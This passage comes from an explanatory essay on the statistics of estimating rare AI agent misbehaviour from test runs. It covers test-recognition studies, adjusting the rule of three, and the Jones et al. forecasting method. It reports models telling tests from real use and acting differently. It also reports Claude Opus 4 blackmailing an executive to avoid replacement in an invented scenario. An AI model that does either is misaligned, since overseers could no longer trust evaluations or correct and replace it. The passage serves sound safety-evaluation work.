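The most troublesome assumption is that the agent will behave later as it did in the observed runs. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham, Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues examined part of this assumption by showing models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asking which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a group of people. Both the models and the people found tests easier to spot when the transcript showed an agent at work than when it showed a chat. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use.

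An agent that recognizes a test may behave differently because of it, and Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) contains some evidence of this. In an invented scenario, Claude Opus 4 could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. When the researchers asked it to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed him in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test. But the researchers didn't control what the model concluded, and whatever led it to one conclusion or the other may also have affected what it did next.

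The effect on the rule of three is simple to work out in the worst case. Suppose the agent recognizes a fraction a of its test runs and never misbehaves in those. Only the other runs count, so

limit on the rate ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − a))

If the agent recognizes 90% of tests, 300 clean runs provide only as much evidence as 30, and the limit is 10%. If it recognizes all of them, the runs set no limit. The team can't easily find out what share of tests the agent recognizes, because an agent may recognize a test without mentioning it in the transcript.

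Good–Turing and Chao1 fail in the same way, because a behavior that an agent never shows during tests belongs to a different population, rather than being a rare species in the one sampled. The best remedy is to read records of real use, where the agent has no test to recognize, and compare the kinds of behavior found there with those found in tests. Any harmful kind that keeps turning up in real use but never in a large number of tests deserves attention. Users' privacy limits how much of this anyone can do, and the comparison comes too late to prevent the first cases.

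### Forecasting a behavior that already has a name

Good–Turing estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind, and ecologists usually advise against extrapolating much beyond twice the sample. A developer may want to forecast a thousand times further ahead. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this, but only if someone has specified the behavior well enough to check whether each answer shows it.

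Jones and colleagues measure how likely each test prompt is to elicit a behavior, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. A single answer shows only whether the behavior occurred that time, and a prompt that nearly always leads to a refusal may lead to a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. They find this probability by taking many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular text. Then they look at the prompts with the highest probabilities, because much of the risk comes from them.

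For each prompt they turn its elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

For the worst prompt in a set of n, this score tends to rise in a straight line as ln n rises. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −ln p by the same factor. If the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two thirds of its earlier value. The forecast then multiplies −ln p by two thirds again for each further tenfold increase.

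| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst one elicits the behavior |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 15 |

A team that took one answer per prompt would almost certainly have seen no cases in the first 1,000 prompts. The rule of three would then have put the upper limit on the average prompt's rate at 0.3%, and the team would have had no warning that the worst prompts were getting steadily worse.

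Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Their forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. That is a wide margin, since the true value could be 1 in 100 when the forecast is 1 in 1,000. But the method did better than a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and across the tests of the worst prompt, the method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

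Jones and colleagues also tried their forecasting method on behavior closer to an agent's. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in sales, medicine and other fields, and measured how often each assistant chose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts of the worst case were off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They acknowledge that answers to these questions may not match what a model does when it has more freedom.

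The method has the same weakness as the others when conditions change. Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, and they did not study what happens when users start asking for different things. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts but have not checked.

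Cost is a further obstacle for agents. Calculating the probability of a particular sentence takes little computation, but an agent can delete a database by many different routes, so researchers have to run it repeatedly from the same starting point and count how often it does so. At $25 a run, which is what building and submitting the iPhone app cost, 100 runs of each of 1,000 tasks would cost $2.5 million. Jones and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping prompts early if they are unlikely to be among the worst, which should help with agents too.
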